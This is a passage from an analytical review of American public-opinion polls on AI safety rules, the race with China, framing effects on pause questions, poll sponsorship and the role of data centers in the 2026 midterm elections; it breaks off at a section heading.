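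RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND interprets this to mean that people want the US to lead partly because they are interested in the technology's opportunities, while their worry comes from their broader view of China. If so, a warning about China may work mainly on people who already distrust the country, however much they know about AI.

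### Choosing between safety and the lead

People who want America to lead in AI may still refuse to give up safety rules for it. Swartz describes a Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, in which a majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress. A majority also wanted stricter AI rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. Since both were majorities of the same sample, at least some voters who wanted to keep the lead put the rules ahead of competitiveness.

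In an April 2026 survey, Change Research posed a starker choice, asking about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China. A majority still chose the rules. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

Other pollsters have offered similar choices in different words. TIME covered a poll by the AI Policy Institute, and Fox News polled voters in late 2025. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports how Trump voters answered in May, separating those who identify with his MAGA movement from the rest. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll from September. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, describes an October survey of about 500 likely voters in each state by Inquire, a Republican pollster's firm.

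| Poll | The cautious option | The option for the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Fox News, late 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage its risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
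| Politico, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% to 42% |
| Politico, May 2026, other Trump voters | The same | The same | 54% chose safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Don't accept that | Split |
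| Inquire, October 2026 | Pass "reasonable" safety measures, even if the US is not always first | Put innovation first, with fewer rules | Iowa 67% to 24%, Ohio 67% to 26% |

In Politico's September poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided over slowing down to reduce that risk. The voters Inquire surveyed a month later had a much easier choice, because few people object to "reasonable" measures and a country that is "not always first" may still be first most of the time. Politico's respondents had to accept a slowdown, which is more drastic than a safety measure, and also the prospect of falling behind.

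The 67% result shows that most voters in two states would not drop safety rules in order to always be first, but not that they would accept China having the best AI. The May poll comes closer to testing that choice, and in it the most loyal Trump voters split evenly. MAGA voters and other Trump voters also answered differently, so it would be a mistake to treat Republicans as a single group.

Inquire's memo reports that Republicans also chose safety measures, by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. If each state's sample contained around 200 Republicans, the margin of error on each lead would be about 13 points, so Iowa's 11-point lead could be due to chance. The memo doesn't disclose who paid for the poll.

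*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that a March 2026 survey found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, commissioned the survey. It had a stake in the result because its members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The survey compared the popularity of different positions, and a respondent could agree with all of them.

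First place may also be easier to give up than control, the concession that cut support for an international slowdown in Fathom's survey.

### Fear of China can also favor rules

People who worry about China may want more AI rules of some kinds, though opponents of regulation tend to assume they will want fewer. Of the ten measures Inquire tested, the most popular was keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands, with 94% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio. Government safety testing before release had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio.

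In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support was higher among Republicans (73%) than among Democrats (59%), though Democrats usually support AI rules more. Most voters also wanted stricter security at AI companies and worried that China would steal the companies' best models.

Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States. Someone with that fear could conclude that American companies must move faster, or that the government must make them secure their models and test what the models can do.

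The cautious option in the AI Policy Institute's question had the United States keep its lead and use it to impose restrictions on everyone, so respondents could choose caution without giving anything up to China. That probably helped the option win by 27 points, and it makes the result a poor measure of what people would sacrifice.

### A lead that few Americans see

People can only choose to give up a lead they think they have, and Pew found that only 12% of Americans think the United States is more advanced than China in developing AI. Another 36% think China is more advanced, 18% think the two are about equal, and 33% aren't sure.

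A poll question that offers stricter rules "even if" the lead goes to China therefore describes a loss that many respondents think has already happened. They might still fear falling further behind, but that is a smaller loss than the one the pollster had in mind. The majorities for safety in these polls probably overstate how many people would give up a lead they valued.

This could also contribute to the difference between the parties, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% to 30%). But it can't explain much of the difference, because only 17% of Republicans think the United States is ahead, compared with 9% of Democrats. Pew asked the same people how important the lead is and who has it, so it could check whether those who think China is ahead rate the lead's importance differently from everyone else.

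In 2018, 52% of Americans already rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 46% rated US research that way, although each respondent judged only one of the two countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in important US-allied countries also increasingly see China as the leader.

### What happens when China comes up

Trade-off polls show which side people choose after reading about both, but not whether the argument about China changed anyone's mind, because everyone reads the same question.

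Two rough comparisons suggest that the argument about beating China changes some people's answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question didn't mention a rival. In Inquire's October poll, which did mention a race, 67% chose safety and about 25% chose innovation, so the share against the rules was about 16 points higher. But Inquire interviewed likely voters in two Republican-leaning states, and its question presented "fewer regulations" as an attractive alternative, so the race may account for only part of the gap.

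The other comparison comes from America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling group. It asked voters whether the rapid development of AI in the United States or China becoming the world leader was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and a plurality chose China. It also asked whether the government should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or put limits on it, both before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the leader. Support for speed rose from about 19% to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

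The estimated effect is around 15 points in both comparisons, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The second comparison has its own problem, because every respondent considered the threat and then answered the same question again. Some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster was looking for, or because being asked again made them reconsider. To separate these effects from that of the threat itself, the pollster would have needed a second group that answered twice without hearing about China.

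### A randomized test from 2018

A randomized experiment provides a comparison group. Researchers pick at random who reads a message, so readers and non-readers are alike on average, and any later difference in their answers comes from the message or from chance.

The best-known test of the race argument dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes what they did. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article with one of these messages:

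- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **Risks of an arms race:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the race could increase that risk, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

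Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, through joint research or common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other. Most people didn't treat the policies as alternatives, much as voters later wanted both strict rules and the lead in AI.

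Neither the nationalist message, which is closest to the argument politicians now make, nor the message about common humanity changed respondents' answers much. The message about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two policies as conflicting. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners who worry about an arms race need to explain the trade-off, since people don't see it for themselves.

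That one positive result could be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be a roughly 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one comparison would look statistically significant. The message about common humanity also warned of a catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the warning alone doesn't explain the difference.

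The weak results are also less conclusive than they might sound. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share who would agree without the message and *d* is the smallest change that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. With 500 people in each of four groups and *p* near 65%, *d* is about 8 points. Zhang and Dafoe measured degrees of agreement rather than a yes or no, so this is only a guide, but a nationalist message that moved five people in a hundred could easily have escaped them.

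The experiment is dated in most respects. It concerned military AI, and its respondents had never used a chatbot. Americans may also see China differently after years of trade disputes and the success of DeepSeek's app. No randomized test of the race argument from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, although one would be cheap. If the effect is really about 15 points, the same formula gives a required sample of only about 160 people per group, so an ordinary national poll could detect it by mentioning China to half of its respondents.

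### Europe and China

Politicians outside the United States make the argument as well. Abiri notes that the European Commission has committed to making Europe a global leader in AI and stresses competitiveness in its plans. But the polls on the trade-off between safety and a national lead come almost entirely from the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in seven countries, including China and Germany, covered national and international rules, but its proposals did not mention a rival country. *Beyond Killer Robots*, a 2026 study of public support for military AI in nine countries, is more about weapons than about the rules companies should follow.

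American results are an unreliable guide to how the argument would affect people in other countries. Chinese respondents were almost evenly divided between safety and innovation before anyone mentioned a race, so there may be fewer people there for the argument to persuade. In Germany, more than two-thirds of choices favored safety, which leaves more room for opinion to shift, but Germans might not care about a lead that their country has never held. A European version of the question would have to describe the loss differently, perhaps as dependence on American or Chinese companies.

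### Why a poll and a message can point in different directions

In a hypothetical example, 65% of voters choose safety over a lead over China in AI, and a speech about China then persuades 12 in every 100 voters to switch to the lead. Safety still wins, by 53% to 47%. A poll can therefore find that most voters prefer safety even when an experiment finds that the speech changes minds, so campaigners for and against safety rules can both cite accurate evidence.

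Trade-off polls and persuasion experiments also present the argument differently. In a trade-off poll, people read one sentence for each side and answer immediately. In a persuasion experiment, they usually read only one side's case, often attributed to a named official or celebrity, with no rebuttal. Actual politics is somewhere in between, because voters hear the race argument from a president and rebuttals from others, but pay more attention to politicians they already trust. That may be one reason MAGA voters were more willing than other Trump voters to put the race first.

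If an experiment finds that one more message about beating China has little effect, it can't show whether the argument never persuaded many people or had already persuaded them. Representative Blake Moore of Utah, according to Mollenkamp, worries that talk of winning the AI race with China has become commonplace. If most people have already heard the argument many times, another message would have little effect, even if earlier ones had changed many minds. In that case, the trade-off polls of 2026 would already reflect the argument's influence.

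### Higher bills to beat China

Some politicians use the race with China to justify local burdens as well as weaker rules. Republicans in Congress have cited it to argue for more coal power and other energy investment for data centers. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Mollenkamp that the argument might rouse Republicans and make data centers more acceptable to them.

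Cassino doubts that the argument about beating China will outweigh voters' concern about electricity prices, though. Voters have faced a similar trade-off between energy prices and national security with the war in Iran, and Cassino thinks they "by and large aren't buying that". Cassino also says voters tend to blame the president for rising prices.

This is an experienced pollster's untested opinion, and a war is an imperfect comparison because its costs and dangers are more visible than those of an AI race. But the local votes give some reason to agree. People in places such as Wilmington, Ohio, refused data centers while national leaders were describing AI as a race with China. Pollsters could test the argument directly by asking about a $10 rise in the monthly power bill, as POLITICO did, and telling half the respondents that the data center would help the country stay ahead of China.

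### If China really pulled ahead

People who say they would accept second place have not yet seen a rival overtake their country, and no poll or message can reproduce that experience.

DeepSeek's chatbot became a success in January 2025. Within weeks, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 2,076 registered voters about China's progress in AI. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a group that campaigns for AI rules. After reading that China's latest models were on par with American ones, 47% said this threatened national security, 30% said China could overtake the US economy and destroy American jobs, and 23% weren't concerned. Respondents could pick only one threat, so the first two figures understate how many people worried about each.

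Despite that alarm, a majority in Change Research's survey the following month chose stricter rules over competitiveness. But Change Research had not asked the question before, so support for rules could have fallen in January and still been above half in March. China catching up was also a milder threat than China pulling ahead would have been. American companies still had models as good as China's, and the average user gained a free app.

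A bigger shock could move public opinion in either direction. If China used a superior system in a cyberattack, some Americans would demand that companies build faster, and others would demand that the government inspect and secure what the companies already have. Since a third of the public can't say who leads today, most people probably wouldn't notice a change in the technical rankings until they heard about it from politicians and the news. Their reaction would depend largely on whether those sources blamed safety rules for the US losing its lead.

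Researchers can't stage such an event, but they can ask the same people the same trade-off question every few months so that they have a measurement from before it happens. RAND and Pew could question the same people again afterward, because both draw their samples from standing panels.

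## How much do wording and other framings change the answers?

A framing effect is a change in people's answers when only the description of a choice changes, for example when a question about AI mentions China. If framing effects are large, any single figure for what people would give up depends as much on how the question is asked as on what the public thinks.

### One article for AI, one against it

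In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to three groups. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, another read one of similar length on its risks, and the control group read nothing more. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the benefits article described personalized lessons, and the risks article warned that students might never learn to write. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's.

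| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear effect | +0.31 |

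The article on risks lowered support for development by 0.67 points, about a ninth of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. The article on benefits had about a third of that effect. (The published results give the same two figures for a separate question on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

Views on regulation moved less than views on development. In one experiment, reading about AI's benefits made people more enthusiastic about AI but did not reduce their support for regulating it. In another, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment did lower support for regulation. Those messages concerned one specific harm, and people who hear that a harm is small have less reason to want rules against it.

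The effects in the 2024 experiment are probably larger than those of ordinary news, because people answered right after reading one side of the argument. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article, ended up with 1,330 people, while the other two groups had 829 and 877. If the people removed were the least interested in AI, the groups differed in their interest as well as in what they had read. Shorter messages have had much smaller effects. In an earlier experiment that used a single sentence, sometimes with a picture, 58% of people supported AI development with no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

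The emotion in a message can also matter. When 1,200 Americans read different appeals about AI wiping out humanity, a fearful appeal raised their sense of the risk most, but a hopeful one raised support for regulation most, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

### Five questions about one pause

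More than 1,000 technology leaders called for that pause in an open letter in the spring of 2023. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the pause in a question that mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks" but gave no counterargument. The following week, YouGov tested three versions of the question on 1,000 adult citizens, each of whom saw only one. Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 people its own version.

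| Version | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3: the letter and its warning | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: the same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: the letter, its warning and its critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities: "some" leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

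Leaving out the letter lowered support by 4 points, and mentioning its critics lowered it by 1. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. It rules out a huge effect of wording but not a moderate one.

The biggest change in YouGov's results came with no change in wording. Support fell from 69% to 61% within about a week, which is too much to be chance alone. The second poll sampled citizens rather than all adults, and it asked about nine ways humanity could end before it asked about the pause. Support was lower even though thoughts of extinction might be expected to make a pause more attractive. People in the first poll may simply have been reacting to fresh news of the letter.

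Rethink Priorities' question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, summarized the view of leaders who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. The neutral answer explains little of the lower support, because about as many people took no side in YouGov's versions, and support is still lowest in the Rethink Priorities poll when those people are left out. The organization attributes the lower support to its more neutral wording, which is plausible, but it also used a different online panel.

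The sample or the date can also change the answers. In another question, Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question three months earlier, and 55% said yes.

### What newer pause questions find

In 2023, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it, according to a roundup of polls by the research group AI Impacts. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey from the summer of 2025, 67% favored a pause and 16% opposed it. That pause would have lasted until stronger regulations were in place, which could take a long time. But it would have applied only to systems that outperform humans at most tasks, so respondents would not have lost any tool they already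 used.

Support for a pause looks much weaker when people can choose something milder. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. If the public had the same views in both surveys, more than half of the people who said yes to Verasight's pause would have preferred something less drastic. Similarly, when the AI Policy Institute asked about a ban on more powerful AI, most voters chose it over no regulation, but not when safety standards were also an option.

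A yes-or-no question about a pause measures how many people would accept one, while a question with several options measures how many prefer it to the other options. The two figures can differ by more than 30 points without anyone changing their mind, and campaigners can quote either.

### What people have in mind when they answer

Answers to general questions about AI are less stable than answers to questions about a pause. In early 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April and found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm.

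Rethink Priorities offered more answers between good and harm than Monmouth did, so people who leaned slightly one way no longer had to choose "equal". The share answering "equal" fell from 46% to 19%, which could account for up to 27 of the 39 points that "more good" gained. But the extra answers can't explain why the share expecting harm fell by 10 points. Rethink Priorities suspects that more people expected harm in Monmouth's poll because it described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might bring a hostile robot to mind.

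For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered its effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

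The company didn't assign people to think about one or the other, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of people. Some respondents may also have made up a reason after the fact. Still, the split is consistent with some Americans using chatbots daily while expecting them to harm the country. A poll that opens with questions about unemployment will probably find more caution than one that opens with questions about the respondent's own use of AI.

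Naming a danger can also raise concern about it. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when the question gave no cause. When the question listed causes, 66% were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons and 46% about extinction from AI. Anyone concerned about extinction from one cause should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming causes evidently prompted some of the worry.

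### Does facing a trade-off change people's priorities?

People might rank safety, privacy and efficiency differently after having to choose among them. An and Zhu (2026), of Peking University and Tsinghua University, registered an experiment to test this, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*. They plan to have 2,000 people rate three goals of AI traffic management (smoother traffic, safety and the privacy of personal data) from 1 to 9. Then 1,800 of them will choose twice between two AI systems, while the other 200 read a neutral description. Everyone will rate the goals again.

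Each system has three features with two possible values each, which makes eight systems and 56 ordered pairs, or about 32 people per pair. The trial's end date is December 31, 2026, and An and Zhu have posted no results. Finding no effect would be hard to interpret, because two quick choices about traffic may be too few to change anyone's values.

The evidence so far is indirect. Naming a drawback barely changed support for Fathom's principles, while the polls on pauses suggest that offering an attractive alternative changes answers most.

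### People who aren't sure

Many people answer these questions without having thought about them much. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which gives people background before asking about policies, 35% of Americans and 50% of independents had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI. Rethink Priorities warns that unfamiliar questions can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

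Undecided people can look decided when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer. But omitting that option made little difference to the main result on the pace of AI development.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov (2026) for The Economist, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
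| Ortutay and Sanders, AP-NORC poll, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Between the first poll and the last, the undecided share fell almost to zero, but the share saying "too fast" rose by only one point, while the other two answers together gained 14. If opinion was otherwise stable from February to September, undecided people mostly chose the less cautious answers when they had to pick. Offering a "not sure" option then makes those with an opinion look more lopsided toward "too fast", and the majority for "too fast" doesn't depend on pushing undecided people into it.

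Uncertainty matters more for the costs of AI than for its benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people early in the year about AI's likely effects over ten years. On medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 10% weren't sure. On household utility costs, 38% expected a negative effect, 14% a positive one and 26% weren't sure. About a quarter of the public has no view on the cost that dominates many disputes over data centers, so a campaign about power bills still has many people to persuade.

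Knowing more doesn't clearly push people toward either side. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. In the seven-country experiment, people who answered all the factual questions correctly preferred safety about as much as everyone else.

### Who paid for the poll

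The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI rules, while Pew Research Center takes no position on them. Both asked Americans in June 2026 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI.

| Answer | Pew Research Center (2026), June 22–28, adults | AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, likely voters |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 52% | 56% |
| More excited | 9% | 18% |
| Equally concerned and excited, or neutral | 37% | 19% |
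| Not sure or no answer | 1% | 6% |

The institute, a campaign group, found slightly more concern than Pew, a neutral body, but also twice as much excitement. Concern outnumbered excitement by three to one in the institute's poll and by nearly six to one in Pew's. The ratios probably differ because Pew had one answer for people who felt both ways, while the institute let people say they were "somewhat" excited or concerned.

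Polls on pausing AI also gave similar results under different sponsors. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that organized the 2023 letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Verasight, a polling company, had found 67% a few months earlier with a similar question. Quinnipiac found a much lower 30% because it offered a different list of options, so the question mattered more than the sponsor.

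But sponsors also choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59%, for national-security testing, to 78%, for mandatory standards over no regulation. The institute presents this as evidence that support persists when questions are reworded, but the eight questions describe several different policies, so the range reflects both wording and the popularity of the policies. None of the questions offered an alternative as appealing as the faster release with continued monitoring that split Fathom's respondents.

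People tend to agree with a statement when they see no opposing one. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, criticizes the Blue Rose Research poll for treating an economy "already rigged for the elite" as settled background and then reporting 64% agreement as confirmation. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the poll's question about whether to help displaced workers or technology companies, which gave two sides.

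AI companies don't seem to have published polls on pausing AI or on safety versus speed, so there is no direct test of how industry sponsorship affects the answers. ITIF's own poll on data centers, which offered a neutral answer and didn't mention AI, found 46% opposed to one nearby. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), found 65% opposed to an "AI data center" in their community. Any sponsor can also leave unwelcome results unpublished, and comparing published polls wouldn't reveal this.

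### Direction, size and ranking

Most rewording doesn't change which side the public favors. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every yes-or-no version of the question, and respondents favored oversight by at least five to two on all eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions. The favored side changes more easily for sweeping measures. In the same poll, voters preferred banning local data centers to allowing them without AI rules, but preferred allowing them with AI rules to a ban. Overall opinions of AI can also reverse, as they did in the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls.

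The size of a majority is much less reliable. Support for the same six-month pause ran from 51% to 69% within a single month, so it is sensible to treat any one figure as accurate to within about ten points. Changing the options can move a figure much further, as the drop from 67% to 30% shows. The claim that more people would accept some sacrifice than refuse it therefore deserves more weight than the claim that "two-thirds" would accept it.

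Electricity and water ranked near the top of opponents' reasons for rejecting a data center in both Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, but their order and percentages differed with the question format. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, water tied with energy use, and fewer than one in five mentioned either. A reason that most people endorse from a list may come to mind for only a few. The choice of reasons on the list can also affect which one ranks first. Quality of life ranked well ahead of electricity prices in Ansolabehere's survey, which asked about both, but a poll that left it out couldn't have shown that.

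## Will public opinion keep AI safety rules in place?

Majority support for AI safety rules seldom disappears when pollsters reword the question. But politicians can ignore a majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave pollsters a chance to measure the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues when they choose a candidate.

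### Why the rules might last

People in different parties support AI safety rules, and in Gallup's 2025 survey they did so even if the rules meant slower AI development. A party that wins power has little reason to repeal rules its own voters like.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match what citizens want are more likely to be trusted, followed and kept in place. They expect more public resistance to policies that put innovation first and let companies regulate themselves. But they base their claim that such rules last on earlier research into other subjects, such as international law and Swiss energy policy. They surveyed each country once, so they couldn't observe whether any rule lasted.

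A federal AI safety law would also be hard to repeal, because its opponents would normally need the House, the Senate and the president, just as its supporters would to pass it. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Gallup poll that found broad support for keeping rules came out the same year.

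### Why a majority may not be enough

Miklian cites research linking business influence to low public attention. A company can lobby a committee to weaken a testing requirement, and most voters who told pollsters they support testing will never hear about the change. The people who follow such details tend to be educated and well paid, and in the seven-country experiment that group cared less about safety than others did.

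The state safety laws passed so far mostly require paperwork from a few large companies, so most people have had no reason to notice any drawbacks. Support could fall if stricter laws had drawbacks that people noticed.

The anger about AI may also be about the local effects of data centers, which safety rules wouldn't change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centers rose while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. In April 2026, Change Research found that mentioning AI in a description of data centers lowered support for building them nationally only from 37% to 35%. The ITIF poll found a bigger difference when it compared data centers for training AI with ones for banking and video. But if people mostly object to bills and noise, a governor can satisfy them by protecting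 them from higher bills and giving them a say over sites, without requiring AI companies to test anything.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the midterms range from 1% to 57%. The 1% figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder, Brent Buchanan, spoke at a Newsweek event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The others come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a pollster's newsletter. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters.

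| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Data centers influenced their vote (after a yes-or-no question) | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
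| TrueDot, the other half | Data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

To test the wording, TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced them at all. The 24-point gap between the two halves suggests that many people will say an issue influenced them unless they have an easy way to say it didn't.

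Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concludes from the exit polls that data centers were a top issue for a majority. That is a generous reading of the NBC figure, because voters rated each issue separately and could call all of them major. About nine in ten gave that rating to government corruption and to the cost of living, and nearly three-quarters gave it to the war in Iran and to immigration enforcement. According to Lundry, data centers were a real issue but not the main one, and they stood out because, of the pressures on household budgets, they were the one people could vote against.

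The exit polls also show that voters can have opinions about AI without giving it much weight when they vote. In CBS News's exit poll, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Cygnal's respondents likewise named AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, though hardly any had based their vote on AI.

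But an issue can decide an election even if few voters call it their main concern. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling Husted "the face of data centers". Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 2.5% of voters switching would account for the whole margin. That equals five in six of the 3% who named data centers as their top issue, or one in ten of those who called the issue crucial. The shares who gave these answers are national, and Ohioans may care more than most, since 21 of the November contests on data centers were in their state.

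### Candidates who ran against data centers

Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that the Republican Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that a Husted loss could weaken support for data centers nationwide. The table shows how the issue came up in some prominent races.

| Race | Role of data centers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, senator | Brown attacked Husted's ties to the industry | Brown (Democrat) |
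| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals, and Governor Greg Abbott moved to restrict data centers in rural areas | Hinojosa (Democrat) |
| South Carolina, senator | Annie Andrews called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Governor Josh Shapiro imposed new limits in August after his Republican opponent accused him of favoring developers | Shapiro (Democrat) |
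| Wisconsin, governor, Democratic primary | Francesca Hong wanted a full moratorium, while David Crowley opposed a statewide one | Crowley |
| Utah, US House, Republican primary | Karianne Lisonbee attacked Blake Moore's position on a huge project, which Moore did not directly oppose | Moore |

Democrats won all four general elections, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats nearly everywhere, so it's unclear how much the data center issue contributed to these wins.

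The candidates in each primary belonged to the same party, so party affiliation can't explain the results, and in both races the candidate who pressed the issue harder lost. Days before the vote, OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported that polls favored Hong. Hong, a democratic socialist, may have lost for many other reasons, and two races are weak evidence. Still, the results are consistent with the issue helping a candidate, but not enough to win. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a campaign to recall the mayor over the city's data center also failed, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor’s Race*.

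The clearest change was in how politicians behaved. Abbott, who had once called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", and Shapiro, who had spent years courting data centers, both became more skeptical as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, told the Newsweek event that he took this as a sign of mounting public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polls. Neither shift was about testing AI systems or limiting what they can do. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, and that data centers made up the largest share of their AI policies.

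Bipartisan agreement could also weaken. A July poll covered in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* found that 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. It also found that opposition was growing faster among Democrats. If voters come to see limits on AI as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians will have less to fear from removing those limits.

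### What the industry's money bought

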